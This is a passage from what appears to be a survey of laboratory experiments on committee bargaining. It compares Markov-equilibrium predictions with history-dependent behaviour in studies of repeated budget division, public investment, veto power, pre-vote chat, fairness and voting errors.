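People have more opportunities to respond to the past if they keep bargaining after they reach an agreement. In *Persistence of power*, Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) had groups of three divide 200 tokens by majority rule in each of several budget cycles. A failed proposal shrank that cycle's tokens by a fifth. After each cycle there was a 70 per cent chance that another would count for payment. Members could exchange public or private messages before each proposal.

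In one version, a lottery picked the first proposer in every cycle. In the other, after a division passed, the members voted on whether its proposer should keep the job. If they voted no, a lottery among all three members picked the next proposer.

The symmetric Markov equilibrium is the same in both versions. The proposer keeps 147 tokens, gives 53 to a partner chosen at random and is voted out if there is a vote. If the proposer stays, each of the other two expects 26.5 tokens in the next cycle, compared with 66.7 if the lottery picks a new one. Members vote after the tokens are divided, so under a Markov strategy they cannot keep a proposer as a reward for generosity.

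Participants usually voted to keep the proposer. Once they had some experience, the same person proposed in each of the first four cycles in 91.7 per cent of groups. In the Markov equilibrium, this should happen in 3.7 per cent of groups. In the version without the vote, it happened by chance in 8.8 per cent.

The version without the vote also allows the more direct test, because every cycle begins in the same state. Agranov and colleagues looked at new proposers who shared the tokens with only one other member. New proposers whom the previous proposer had left out chose to share with that person in 17 per cent of cases. Those who had been the previous proposer's partner chose that person in 82 per cent. If members ignored the past, these rates would be about the same. However, the comparison covers a minority of divisions, since 72 per cent of those that passed immediately gave all three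 members a substantial share.

Fixed habits could produce some persistence without memory, if some people always share with one partner and others with everybody. In the version without the vote, the proposer shared with only one partner in 28 per cent of immediate agreements. The same person proposes again a third of the time, so if only habits mattered, one such division would be followed by another about 52 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 87 per cent, which suggests that new proposers were continuing what their group had done.

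Agranov and colleagues contrast these results with experiments in which a committee bargains only once. In those experiments, most divisions exclude as many members as possible and favour the proposer, as in the stationary equilibrium. Repeating the game made equal sharing much more common, although only memory and conversation linked one cycle to the next.

### When actions change the state

Markov strategies allow more varied behaviour when past actions have lasting effects. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), in *Legislative Bargaining and the Dynamics of Public Investment*, studied committees of five that received 20 units in every round. The committees could pay these out or invest them in a project that lasted from round to round and benefited everyone. In each round, each member earned twice the square root of the project's size. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance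 of another.

The state is the size of the project. In the Markov equilibrium, members invest too little, partly because a larger project today leads later proposers to invest less. Requiring more votes reduces this underinvestment, because a proposer has to consider more members' interests. The table shows the size of the project after ten rounds.

| Who must agree | Median observed | Markov equilibrium | Best for the group |
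|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | 12.5 | 1.4 | 200 |
| Three of five | 30.3 | 29.8 | 200 |
| All five | 63.1 | 72 | 200 |

Committees that needed three or five votes could have invested everything in all ten rounds in an equilibrium with history-dependent strategies. None came close to doing so. The most successful majority committee invested everything for seven rounds, which brought its project to 140, and then stopped. But committees invested far more at the start than they would in the Markov equilibrium. Under majority rule, the median project reached 30.7 after two rounds, compared with a predicted 14.

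The close fit at round ten rests on few observations, since only about one match in 13 is expected to last that long. Battaglini and colleagues find that voters were forward-looking and that past events had only a small effect. Under majority rule, members also tended to vote against proposers who kept a lot for themselves. A Markov strategy can respond to how much the current proposer keeps, so this pattern is not evidence of memory.

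In a later experiment, *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) compared projects that let people withdraw contributions with projects that did not. The projects were smaller when withdrawal was possible, as in the Markov equilibrium.

Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, used a prisoner's dilemma with two states, which makes it easier to separate the state from the history. Payoffs are much better in the high state. The game moves up to the high state only if both players cooperate, and falls back only if both defect. If one player defects in the high state, the next round still begins in the high state, just as it would if both had cooperated, so a player using a Markov strategy must act the same way in both cases.

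In the 2015 version of the paper, Vespa and Wilson report that most participants reached the efficient outcome by responding to past play when each player's choice strongly affected both the other's current payoff and the future state. When the experimenters removed either effect, more people responded only to the state. A richer set of states also led to more Markov behaviour, but adding a little noise did not.

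People appear to use history when doing so offers a large enough gain, though cooperation can be difficult even then. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020), participants drew on a shared resource, and their choices changed the game they faced next. The most common behaviour fitted an equilibrium in Markov strategies even when cooperation would have paid well. Markov strategies became less common as the incentive to cooperate grew. Vespa suggests that a changing game makes it harder to guess what others will do, which may discourage cooperation.

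In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of participants harvested a resource in continuous time. Different pairs settled at different resource levels, and simple rules of thumb led to about the same level as the best equilibrium. Aggressive strategies were sensitive to the starting resource level, and players can respond to that state without remembering what the other player did.

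### A member who can block everything

In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari 2021), three members divide a fixed amount in every period, and a proposal needs two votes, including that of the member with a veto. The state is last period's division, as in Kalandrakis's model. In the Markov equilibrium that Nunnari analyses, the veto player's share eventually gets arbitrarily close to the whole amount.

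The veto player takes everything more slowly when the other members are patient. Suppose the veto player has two thirds, member 1 has one third and member 2 has nothing. If members cared only about the present, member 2 would let the veto player take everything. But a patient member 2 also values its one-in-three chance of proposing next and taking member 1's third. At δ = 0.9 that chance is worth about 0.1 today, and member 2 loses it if the veto player takes everything now. The veto player therefore has to give member 2 a share in return for its vote.

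The experiment compared committees with more and less patient members. Most divisions gave money only to the veto player and one other member. The veto player's share grew over time, and it grew faster in less patient committees. Only divisions that gave the veto player most of the money were stable. Veto players shared more evenly with their partners when members were more patient.

These results agree with the Markov equilibrium, but not all of them test the Markov restriction. Nunnari proves that when members are impatient enough, the only permanent outcome in any subgame perfect equilibrium, including those with history-dependent strategies, is that the veto player takes everything. Patient committees are the better test because they can sustain many divisions.

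Theorists have also not settled which equilibrium to use. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (2025) derives a different equilibrium by requiring that groups of players cannot gain by deviating together. In that analysis, a veto and a greater chance of proposing can be substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable.

### What conversation changes

A message that doesn't affect anyone's payoff or options is not part of the state, so a Markov strategy cannot respond to it unless it reveals something about the sender's preferences. Yet messages have large effects in bargaining experiments, and those effects depend on the voting rule.

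According to the survey, Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let committees of five chat before dividing a single budget by majority rule. Members used private messages to tell the proposer how little they would accept. The proposer then chose the members who would accept the least and kept more, which brought the division closer to the one in the stationary equilibrium. Under unanimity, members talked mostly in public about fairness, and the divisions became more equal and delays less common.

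Participants in the repeated game often talked about the future. One asked, "ok wanna 100/100 every time?" Agranov and colleagues found that a private, self-interested message like this raised the chance of a two-person division by 68 percentage points when a lottery picked every proposer, and by 48 points when members could re-elect the proposer. Public appeals to fairness made such divisions less likely. The messages seem to have helped groups choose among the many equilibria, including ones in which players reward a partner's loyalty.

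Agranov and colleagues did not run their repeated game without chat, so they cannot say how much of the loyalty would have developed if players could not talk. The one-budget experiments suggest that chat alone does not produce loyalty, since chat made proposers greedier under majority rule.

### Fairness, mistakes and grudges

A member who refuses $4.50 because it seems unfair looks the same as one who expects a reward for refusing. Fairness is therefore an obvious alternative explanation to history dependence, but members would have to care about fairness to themselves rather than to everyone. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer found that voters cared mainly about their own share and readily approved proposals that left two others with nothing.

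People are even less concerned about equality when a group divides a loss. In *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses*, Kim and Lim (2019) had committees of three or five decide who should bear a fixed cost. Under majority rule with three members, one stationary equilibrium puts the whole cost on one person. In another, the proposer pays nothing, a partner pays a third and the remaining member pays two thirds. Many such equilibria exist because a proposer who already pays nothing gains nothing by shifting more of the cost.

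Most committees of three that used majority rule made one person pay everything. In committees of five, either one person paid everything or two paid half each. A stationary equilibrium, in which players' strategies ignore the past, fits these results well, but the stationarity assumption alone could not have predicted which such equilibrium people would play.

Voters' mistakes can also make proposers look generous, because a proposer may earn more by offering more than the minimum if voters sometimes refuse acceptable offers. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer calculated from their first experiment that proposing the stationary division would earn the proposer only $7.76 on average, because so many voters would refuse $4. Keeping $15 and offering two partners $5 each would earn $13.38 on average. Voting errors therefore explain why proposers offered $5, but not why they seldom tried to keep $15.

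Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, cite theoretical work showing that a dislike of inequality cannot explain the nearly equal shares within coalitions. They also cite work that can explain these shares by assuming that players make random errors and allow for one another's errors.

Grudges are harder to separate from strategic punishment. A proposer who leaves out someone who was greedy last time may be carrying out a threat that keeps others in line, or may enjoy getting even. If the proposer enjoys getting even, the earlier greed affects their preferences, so even a Markov strategy can respond to it. Agranov and colleagues' comparison of 17 and 82 per cent shows that people responded to how others had treated them, but not which of these motives they had.

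### Can a permissive theory be wrong?

Battaglini and colleagues regard their results as support for the Markov equilibrium, because it came much closer to the data than the best history-dependent equilibrium did. But there are many history-dependent equilibria, some of them less cooperative, so groups that fail to reach the best one may still be responding to the past.

Agranov and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson. Similar groups under the same rules settled on equal division among three, equal division between two, or an unequal split, and they doubt that any single refinement could predict this. They see this variety as a finding that a theory should explain.

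Rational play could produce such variety, given the range of subgame perfect outcomes that Herings and colleagues found. But if the theory allows almost any division, observing a particular one is hardly evidence for it.

An experiment can still contradict the theory, because what a player can gain by refusing a proposal is limited even with history-dependent strategies. Miller and colleagues tested this in groups of three that divided 100 tokens. After each failed proposal, talks had a one-in-three chance of ending, and if they ended, each player received a fixed amount. In one version these amounts were 0, 0 and 60.

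Suppose all three must agree. The third player can always get 60 by refusing everything until the talks end, so the other two, who get nothing if the talks end, can never expect more than 40 between them. If one of these two refuses an offer, the talks have a two-in-three chance of continuing, and that player can then expect at most 40, so refusing is worth at most 26.7 tokens. If that player's vote is decisive, no promised reward or punishment can justify turning down 30.

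Miller and colleagues found that some refusals were clearly against the voter's financial interest. They conclude that subgame perfect equilibrium cannot explain the behaviour they observed, even if the Markov restriction is dropped and strategies can depend on the whole history. Those refusals have to be explained by what the voters wanted or by mistakes they made.
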